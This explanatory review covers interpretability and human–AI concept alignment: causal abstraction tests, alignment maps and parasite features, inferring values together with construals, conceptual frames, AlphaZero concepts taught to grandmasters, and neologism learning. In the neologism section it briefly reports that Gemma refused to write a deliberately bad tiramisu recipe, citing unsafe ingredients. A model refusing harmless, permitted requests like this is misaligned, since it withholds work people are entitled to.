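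| Network's concepts | Correct actions without intervention | Matches when the engineer trusts the names | Matches when the engineer exchanges the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 4 of 4 | 32 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Swapped | 4 of 4 | 20 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Merged | 4 of 4 | 24 of 32 | 24 of 32 |

Suppose the engineer copies the value of the "red light" output from an image of an empty road into a scene with a pedestrian and a red light. The designers' rule still requires the car to stop for the pedestrian, but the car with the merged network drives on, because its "red light" output was the only one that responded to the pedestrian. Exchanging the names of the outputs fixes the swapped network but not the merged one. The test requires the engineer to know what is on the road in each image, so it needs some of the concept labels that the designers had hoped to do without.

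### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) give a general theory of such tests. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which consist of variables and a rule for computing each variable from the others. The simplest intervention replaces one of these rules with a fixed value.

An alignment connects the two models. It assigns a separate group of the network's units to each variable in the algorithm, possibly leaving some units over, and translates the values of each group into values of the variable. Let τ translate the network's whole state in this way, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *i* that the alignment covers,

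τ(state of the network after *i*) = state of the algorithm after ω(*i*).

In other words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same state as translating the change and making it in the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. That information comes from the assignment of units to variables.

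Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network that compares two pairs of shapes. The answer is yes if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. They built the network by hand so that four units compare the first pair and four others compare the second.

| Input | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | yes | no | no |
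| Source: square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | no | yes | no |
| Base, with the second comparison copied from the source | yes | yes | yes |

The network outputs "no" for both inputs but "yes" after the intervention, as the algorithm predicts. Three shapes in four positions give 81 inputs, and there are 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base input and a separate source input for each comparison. Geiger and colleagues provide code to verify that the network and the algorithm agree in all of them.

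In a trained network, a concept is often spread over many units. Suppose *p* is 1 if there is a pedestrian and *r* is 1 if there is a red light, but one unit holds *p* + *r* and another holds *p* − *r*. Copying either unit would affect both concepts. Half the sum of the two units is *p*, and half their difference is *r*, so researchers can calculate *p* and *r*, replace one of them, and convert back to unit values.

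A reversible function called an alignment map, φ, makes this conversion. Researchers compute φ(*h*) for an activation *h*, replace the entries they have assigned to the concept, apply the inverse φ⁻¹, and let the network continue. They usually find φ by training it until the altered network gives the answers the algorithm predicts. This method, distributed alignment search, normally allows only rotations, which turn the activation space without stretching it.

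### Matching any network to any algorithm

The general definition requires φ to be reversible but not to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this makes the test uninformative. With no further limit on φ, some map will match any network to any algorithm for the same task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- It is possible to list all the inputs one after another, as with texts and digital images.
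- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer is the network's clear first choice for some activation.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly.

The paper proves that transformers with random starting weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, ignoring rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory, though it seems to hold for language models in practice.

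The proof constructs φ as an enormous lookup table. It first makes every entry of φ(*h*) uniquely identify the whole input. For 18 + 11, the entry assigned to the carry is then enough to work out that the carry is 0. When researchers copy this entry into the run on 27 + 64, one entry identifies 18 + 11 and the others identify 27 + 64, a combination that no ordinary input produces.

That combination determines the algorithm's answer, 81. No ordinary input uses the combination, so φ⁻¹ can be defined to send it to any unused activation for which the network outputs 81. By the third assumption, at least one activation gives that output. Small enough changes to this activation don't alter the output, so there is a continuous region of suitable activations. The region contains uncountably many points, but only countably many interventions are possible, so an unused activation is always available.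 Repeating the construction at each layer gives a map that passes every interchange test.

The network need not compute a carry, since the map computes it. The same construction would succeed for an algorithm that first checked whether 27 was prime and then added the numbers by one of two equivalent methods. Like Putnam's permutations of reference, the construction preserves every relation the test examines without showing that the translation is right.

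A map can exist even if nobody can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They compared rotations with reversible neural networks, which can represent much more complicated maps. On a version of the task with two pairs, rotations were much less accurate at the third layer of a small trained network than at earlier layers. That pattern would normally suggest where the network stores each comparison, but the reversible networks were nearly perfectly accurate at every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even when the small network had random, untrained weights.

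The researchers also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each model reads a story that introduces Juana and Kristi and stops just before naming the person Kristi gives something to, and it has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Only the two largest models learned the task, but flexible maps reached a 100% match with the algorithm on models of every size with random weights. The most complex map matched the largest model to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

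These maps also worked on unseen test examples, so they hadn't simply memorised individual sentences. But accuracy was low when the test used different names from the training examples. One proposed algorithm for the task with two pairs only copied the first item and did the rest in a single step. The flexible map for this algorithm scored over 99% on its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million. The researchers concluded that the map was probably too small to represent the complicated function their proof describes.

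### Missing concepts and inventing them

Restricting φ to linear maps, such as rotations, avoids this theorem but assumes that networks store concepts linearly. If a network stores a concept in some other way, a linear map could miss it. A more flexible map could find it, but might also find concepts that the network doesn't use. There is no agreed way to weigh a map's complexity against a better match, a problem that Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma.

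It is unclear how often linear maps miss something important. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that researchers had found non-linear representations of causal variables in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, but not yet in any pretrained large language model. Some concepts in language models need more than one dimension. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle, but a linear map can still isolate the plane that contains it.

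A flexible probe can mislead researchers, as happened with a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for the colour of the disc on each square and needed a non-linear probe to find it. Neel Nanda and colleagues later got closer to the network's own concept with a more limited, linear probe, which worked when it looked for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move. That player's discs are black on black's turn and white on white's turn, so a flexible probe could work out the colour by combining ownership with whose turn it was. *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* describes how, more generally, a result can shift from showing that a model represents a concept to showing that a probe can compute it.

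Geiger and colleagues nevertheless think the general theory shouldn't assume linearity, because that could rule out meaningful structure. They would treat each way of dividing up an activation as a hypothesis to test by experiment. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case whether to assume linearity. In their language-model experiment, the success of linear maps followed the model's own progress on the task much more closely than the success of flexible maps did, which seems to favour linear maps. But they could not justify that intuition formally, and a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

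### False concepts found by linear maps

*Parasite Features* shows that restricting φ to linear maps is not enough either. In the example of the extra gender neuron, suppose that two numbers summarise the model's activation: *g*, the neuron's value, and *n*, which makes the model write "is" when negative and "are" when positive. The value of *g* is −1 for "the man next to the counter" and +1 for "the woman next to the counter". For both, *n* = −0.5, so the model correctly continues with "is".

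Now suppose that φ converts these numbers to their sum and difference, which is a 45-degree rotation apart from a constant factor.

| Activation | *g* + *n* | *n* − *g* | *g* | *n* | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Woman | 0.5 | −1.5 | +1 | −0.5 | is |
| Man, with *g* + *n* copied from woman | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | are |

Copying the sum makes the model write "are", as though it had a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs, but it has no such rule. The map connects a direction that distinguishes the two inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can create one whenever both directions exist and the inputs are well enough separated, and prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

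Experiments on pretrained models produced the same effect. In Pythia-1b, the researchers trained a map that made a subject's gender control whether the model preferred a singular or plural verb. In Llama-3.1-8B, they looked for the carry in two-digit addition, which an existing benchmark had suggested as a plausible variable. Rotations had failed to find the carry, but adding a simple linear step in two dimensions was enough for the interchange tests to work.

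The researchers then erased the two dimensions they had found using the map, to check whether the model needed them. Its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while erasing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so a model that had lost the carry should have made far more mistakes. Networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this is strong evidence against the supposed carry but not proof. The researchers could also train maps that used the same signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which makes it even less plausible that they had found the model's method.

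The researchers could also recognise a parasite by plotting the results of interventions. In the plots for real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences each lay in the region where interventions produced the matching verb form. For the parasites, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

Some researchers disagree about when such a connection is spurious. Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion in 2024, in which an intervention combines a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that using a direction the network ignores is not wrong in itself, because a real representation may partly overlap with it. This reply applies less to the gender example, because English has no rule connecting a subject's gender with whether its verb is singular or plural.

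### Restricting the alignment map

Researchers who study probes have long faced a similar choice between simple and flexible tools. Some test how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels, and others measure how much accuracy improves as the probe becomes more complex. Both methods apply to alignment maps. Another useful control is to run the same search on an untrained network, because a map that succeeds there must be doing much of the task itself. Testing on new names or numbers would reveal maps that depend on the examples used to find them.

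Researchers can also limit how far a linear map may stretch an activation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that several alignment maps can exist between the same pair of causal models. Its definition of a representation uses linear maps that cannot increase the length of any vector. Such a limit stops a map from amplifying a faint signal enough to change the answer. It would not exclude the 45-degree rotation in the gender example, because a rotation does not lengthen vectors.

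*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes taking restrictions from theories of language. One example is vowel harmony, in which the vowels of a word have to match. In Turkish, the plural of "at" (horse) is "atlar", while the plural of "ev" (house) is "evler", because the vowel in the ending depends on the vowel before it. The ending meaning "in" or "at" varies in the same way, between "-da" and "-de". If researchers find what seems to be a harmony feature by studying plurals, changing it should also switch "-da" and "-de", and should not turn a plural into a singular. A map that only exchanges "-lar" and "-ler" would probably fail this test.

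This restriction makes a claim about a model easier to refute, because the theory predicts effects that the map was not trained to produce. It would exclude the rule connecting gender with verb number. A comparable restriction based on arithmetic would not exclude the false carry in Llama, because the usual method of addition involves carrying. Relying on human theories also favours human concepts. If a model handled word endings by some unfamiliar but reliable principle, researchers who allowed only the variables of linguistic theory might never find it.

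### The next input

Even a simple alignment can give the wrong explanation if the test inputs are too limited. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an online post, gives an example that works like a machine with two switches. The first switch turns on a lamp through a relay, and the second has no effect on the lamp. In every input considered, both switches are in the same position.

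Suppose someone explains the machine as "the switch operates the relay, and the relay turns on the lamp", but aligns "the switch" with the second switch. The explanation passes the test for causal abstraction because it predicts the lamp correctly for both inputs, and also when someone forces the relay on or off. But when the first switch is on and the second is off, the explanation wrongly predicts that the lamp will be dark.

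A reader replied that any causal model needs assumptions about its inputs. Suppose an abstraction is valid for a model *M* on inputs 1 to *n*. One can always define another model, *M*⁺, as follows:

*M*⁺(*j*) = *M*(*j*), for every *j* from 1 to *n*
*M*⁺(*n* + 1) = an answer that the abstraction does not predict

The abstraction fits both models on the first *n* inputs but is wrong about *M*⁺ on the next one, much as plus and quus agree until the numbers get large enough. The post's author found this unsurprising and agreed that researchers need assumptions to exclude such cases. But the author's main objection was that the explanation of the lamp is already wrong for the original two inputs, because it names a switch that does nothing. In Carnap's terms, the explanation has the right extension but the wrong intension.

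Another reader suggested adding a condition to the explanation, such as "only when both switches are in the same position". Explanations that hold only in typical conditions can be useful, since networks often learn rules that almost always work but fail on specially constructed inputs. The author agreed that the condition would make the predictions correct, but not that it would make the second switch a cause.

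An engineer with access to the machine can settle the question by setting the switches differently, even if nobody does so in normal use. *M*⁺ is a harder case because the engineer may not know which input to try. The parts that produce the unexpected answer could be among the units the alignment leaves unassigned, where they would not affect the output for any of the first *n* inputs.

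## Experiments on whether people can notice, repair or learn a machine's concepts

Researchers who test a network can choose its inputs and change its internal states, but most people who work with an AI system see only what it does. The system, in turn, can usually observe only their actions and words. Each side has to infer what the other wants, and the inference can fail if it attributes the wrong concepts to the other. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2023) gives the example of someone who stands in a bike lane while waiting to cross a road. An observer who assumes this person knows what a bike lane is might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

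### Inferring values and concepts together

Inverse reinforcement learning is a standard way to work out what people value from what they do. It looks for the rewards *R* that best explain an observed path ζ, and assumes that the person knows what each action will lead to:

*P*(*R* | ζ) ∝ *P*(ζ | *R*) *P*(*R*)

Rane and colleagues drop that assumption. Their observer also infers a construal *C*, which is the person's own simplified picture of what their actions will do:

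*P*(*R*, *C* | ζ) ∝ *P*(ζ | *R*, *C*) *P*(*R*, *C*)

In the main example, Alice wants coffee and can get it from a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. Some buildings in the city are unlocked, and she could walk through them if she knew this. Suppose that on Monday the bakery is on the street, and she goes there. On Tuesday and Wednesday she is in districts where the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, and she goes to the fast-food restaurant. Suppose also that 90% of the time people choose the best option they are aware of, and that four explanations of Alice's behaviour are equally likely at the start.

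| Alice prefers | Knows about the unlocked buildings? | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Bakery | no | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 |
| Fast food | yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Fast food | no | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the buildings compares only the two "yes" rows and concludes with 90% confidence that she prefers fast food. An observer who considers all four rows gives an 82% probability that she prefers the bakery. Without Monday's choice, an observer could not distinguish a bakery lover who overlooks the buildings from someone who likes fast food.

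Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much reward an observer could lose by ignoring construals:

loss ≤ γ *r* *D* / (1 − γ)²

Here *r* is the size of the largest reward, γ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before, and *D* measures how far the person's picture of the world is from the truth. If γ is 0.9 and *r* is 1, the limit is 90*D*. Mistaking an unlocked door for a wall makes *D* equal to 2 and the limit 180, but the total rewards of two courses of action can never differ by more than 20. The formula is therefore informative only for small mismatches, and the argument about large ones relies on simulations.

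In the simulations, walkers moved through mazes towards a pink or a yellow goal. Some knew that they could pass through light-coloured notches in the walls, and others treated the walls as solid. In the hardest case, a walker who preferred pink but overlooked the notches reached the pink goal in only one maze out of three. The standard method inferred with high confidence that this walker preferred yellow, while the method that inferred both the walker's preference and its awareness of the notches got the preference right.

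Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people, who judged whether each walker realised that the notches were open and whether it preferred pink to yellow. In each of the three easier cases, 98% or 99% of participants got the preference right. In the hardest case 70% did, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Across the four cases, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the standard one, though four points are very few for a correlation.

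The instructions helped participants considerably by warning them that the notches were hard to see, that some walkers might not pay attention to them, and that a goal could therefore seem out of reach. The experiment shows that most people can allow for a difference in concepts once somebody has described it. It did not test whether they would notice a difference without the warning, or whether they would do as well with a machine, whose misunderstandings may be less familiar. The joint method also had help, because the researchers gave it only two construals to choose between. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless more features.

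### Repairing a difference in meaning during joint work

Shared words can hide a difference between a person's concepts and an AI system's when neither checks for one. In the main example in *Alignment Games*, a client asks for a science-camp poster to be "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The client wants less text and bolder shapes, but the AI system produces bright colours, rounded lettering and cartoons. Both readings are reasonable. If the client answers that the poster is too childish, the system could change the colours, the lettering or the cartoons, and might remove something the client liked.

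The paper proposes that the system show its working interpretation, which it calls a conceptual frame. A frame lists the attributes that matter (such as colour and amount of text), their preferred values, how they depend on one another, what limits apply and which attributes take priority. The client and the system then repair the frame in a cycle:

1. One of them notices a sign that they mean different things.
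2. One of them makes a "move" to diagnose or correct the difference.
3. The other accepts the move, rejects it or suggests something else.
4. They revise their frames and check whether the remaining difference still matters for the task.

A move can add information, such as the fact that children will see the poster from across a hallway. It can suggest another way of thinking, such as comparing the poster to a museum display instead of a birthday invitation. Or it can edit the frame directly, by putting readability ahead of novelty.

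Another example is a tool that writes quiz questions from textbook passages. Teachers had found that the AI had trouble choosing what to focus on. Under the proposal, the tool would show that it judged importance partly by how often a name appeared. The teacher could delete that criterion, ask what a student would need to know to apply the idea of energy transfer to a new problem, and give more weight to causes and effects.

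*Alignment Games* proposes a framework but does not test it with users. It reinterprets three problems from earlier studies of other systems, and it acknowledges that a difference in concepts may not have caused them. Nobody has yet compared people who use the framework's moves with people who just keep rewriting their prompts.

A trial would also have to check that the displayed frame affects the output, because the paper treats the frame as a tool for discussion and does not assume that it reveals the model's internal state. A client could test one entry by changing it and seeing whether the poster changes to match. A harder problem is that the cycle starts only when somebody sees a sign of trouble. A passenger in the merged car, for example, would see only correct driving and have no reason to start the cycle.

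### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess can be used to test whether people can learn a concept from a machine, because the best players and programs are easy to identify. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found many human concepts in its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. Their study began without labels, unlike the one that probed a chess transformer for six known concepts.

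AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. Schut and colleagues reasoned that if it prefers one continuation to another because of some concept, that concept should be more strongly present along the preferred line. Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the network's activation at step *t* of the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ its activation at the same step of a worse line. They searched for a vector *v* such that

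*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*,

and made the sum of the absolute values of its entries as small as possible, which favours vectors with few non-zero entries. (A vector of zeros satisfies the inequalities trivially, so any working version needs a further condition to exclude it.) For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They compared the preferred line with several worse ones that branched off at different points, to make it less likely that *v* would mix unrelated ideas.

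*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, tested the search on concepts that already had labels. In one late layer, the inequalities held for 99% of new cases when the concept was the presence of a certain piece, and for 76% when the concepts came from the chess program Stockfish. Amplifying a concept's vector inside the network brought AlphaZero's moves closer to that concept, which is some evidence that the network uses these vectors.

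The researchers then filtered the unlabelled vectors to find concepts that were advanced, teachable and new.

- **Advanced.** They searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo rating scale, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other.
- **Teachable.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. A useful concept had to help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
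- **New.** They recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's positions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

Fewer than 2% of the original vectors passed both the teaching and novelty filters. But the novelty score compares games, not what players know. A grandmaster might understand an idea that rarely comes up in human play because opponents avoid the positions that lead to it.

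Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk about the study, Kim (2023) explained that the team left out verbal explanations because methods for generating them can fail. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

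| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, however, those rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice 0.32. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had so few participants.

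One of the puzzles shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on another square, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later for a lasting advantage. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

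### New words for a machine's concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples because they could find patterns in them. In other fields, people may need a word for a machine's concept before they can discuss it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for inventing such words, much as Cappelen and Dever imagined people adopting "gloobish". They add that a new word discourages false assumptions. Researchers who call part of a network a "sentiment neuron", for example, may forget to ask how it differs from what people mean by sentiment.

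Their method teaches a language model a new word without changing anything else in the model:

1. Add the word to the vocabulary and give it a vector, copied from an existing word or chosen at random.
2. Write prompts that use it, such as "Give me a … answer", and pair each one with a preferred response and a rejected one.
3. Adjust only the new word's vector, so that the preferred responses become more probable relative to the rejected ones.

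The model responds to any prompt without the new word as it did before. In one test, the researchers trained a word for Google's model Gemma to capture the model's own standard of a good answer. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them out of five, and training used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response. Gemma's average score was 3.8 for answers to prompts that asked for "extremely" good answers in this new sense, and 3.2 for answers to prompts that asked for "extremely not" good ones. When asked for a bad tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, citing unsafe ingredients, and refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers.

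A second study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), examined how to find out what a trained word means. The researchers taught a later version of Gemma new words for seven simple kinds of answer, using 2,100 examples for each. They then asked the model to describe each word or list synonyms for it. The model could invent these descriptions, so the researchers used a test they call plug-in evaluation: they put each description into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. In the table, 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% matches the training examples.

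| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The score of 127% shows a weakness in the check. For wrong answers, the long description called for random words, strings of characters or refusals. A judge will mark such replies as wrong, but they are quite different from a fluent answer that contains a mistake, so two instructions with different meanings can get similar scores.

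In an earlier, informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues tested the word "lack", which Gemma had listed as a synonym for a new word they had trained for single-sentence answers. When they asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median reply from another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that seems unrelated to human readers but has a consistent effect on models.

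They relied on their own sense of English and did not test other people. Someone asked for "a lack answer" might well reply curtly too, given how odd the request is. The effect is at least specific to certain words, since "record", another synonym that Gemma gave for single-sentence answers, did not shorten its replies. But all these tests used the same form of request, so they do not show that Gemma associates "lack" with brevity in ordinary sentences.

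Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, ran a replication on a different model, Mistral 7B, and found less strangeness. They trained it on one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. The first cut the average reply from 303 words to 53, about as well as a plain instruction did. Its synonyms included "brief" and "succinct", and those for the second included "childlike" and "simple". The model sometimes also made up words, such as "poornessily", which it explained as making things easy to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the trained word, because it had rarely appeared in the responses the model learned from. This possibility makes a made-up word weak evidence that the model has a strange concept.

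A trained word should also keep its meaning when combined with others. With Gemma, combinations such as asking for a flattering single sentence worked quite well. With Mistral, the word for children's answers produced 69% of the intended change by itself but only 23% when the prompt also asked for a short answer.

New words can also leave out details. *Concept Tokens* (2026) describes a word trained to stand for an imaginary tower in Montevideo. The model used the word sensibly in analogies and other tasks, but it wavered between Montevideo and Buenos Aires when completing a sentence about the tower's location. It did not have this problem with a word trained for the Eiffel Tower, since it already had information about the real one.

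### Whether the learner has the same concept

One grandmaster may have scored higher after learning AlphaZero's concept, for example, and another after learning only to distrust natural moves and look harder for quiet ones. Schut and colleagues recognise the second possibility, but they think top players are less prone to it because they search for unusual ideas anyway.

A control group would help separate the two lessons. Some grandmasters could study AlphaZero's play in positions unrelated to the concept and then take the same final test. Schut and colleagues made this comparison with the student networks but not with people. The networks learned much more from a concept's own positions than from random ones. Researchers could also add puzzles that look similar but where the natural move is best. A player who had only become suspicious of natural moves would do worse on those, while a player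 who had learned when AlphaZero's idea applies would not.

People's descriptions of their strategies can provide evidence that their scores cannot. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) had players demonstrate a task for the next generation of players and also write a description of their strategy that the next generation did not see. In populations that combined people and machines, about 30% to 50% of the people in each generation explicitly described the best strategy. In populations of people only, almost nobody did, except in one population that discovered the strategy for itself. Many people who learned from the machines' discovery could therefore say what they were doing, which mere copying would not explain.

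That comparison was possible because the researchers could state the strategy themselves. Schut and colleagues could describe AlphaZero's concepts only roughly, and they concede that it may not be clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. A grandmaster's explanation could be sensible and still differ from what the vector represents. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero, whose responses would show them where an idea stops working.

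People can use a new word for a machine's concept without learning the concept. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers that are more probable than a reference answer according to a stronger model, Gemini. Prompts that used the word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts that gave five examples instead. To test whether people who use the word have learned the concept, researchers could show them pairs of new answers and ask which one Gemini would assign a higher probability.
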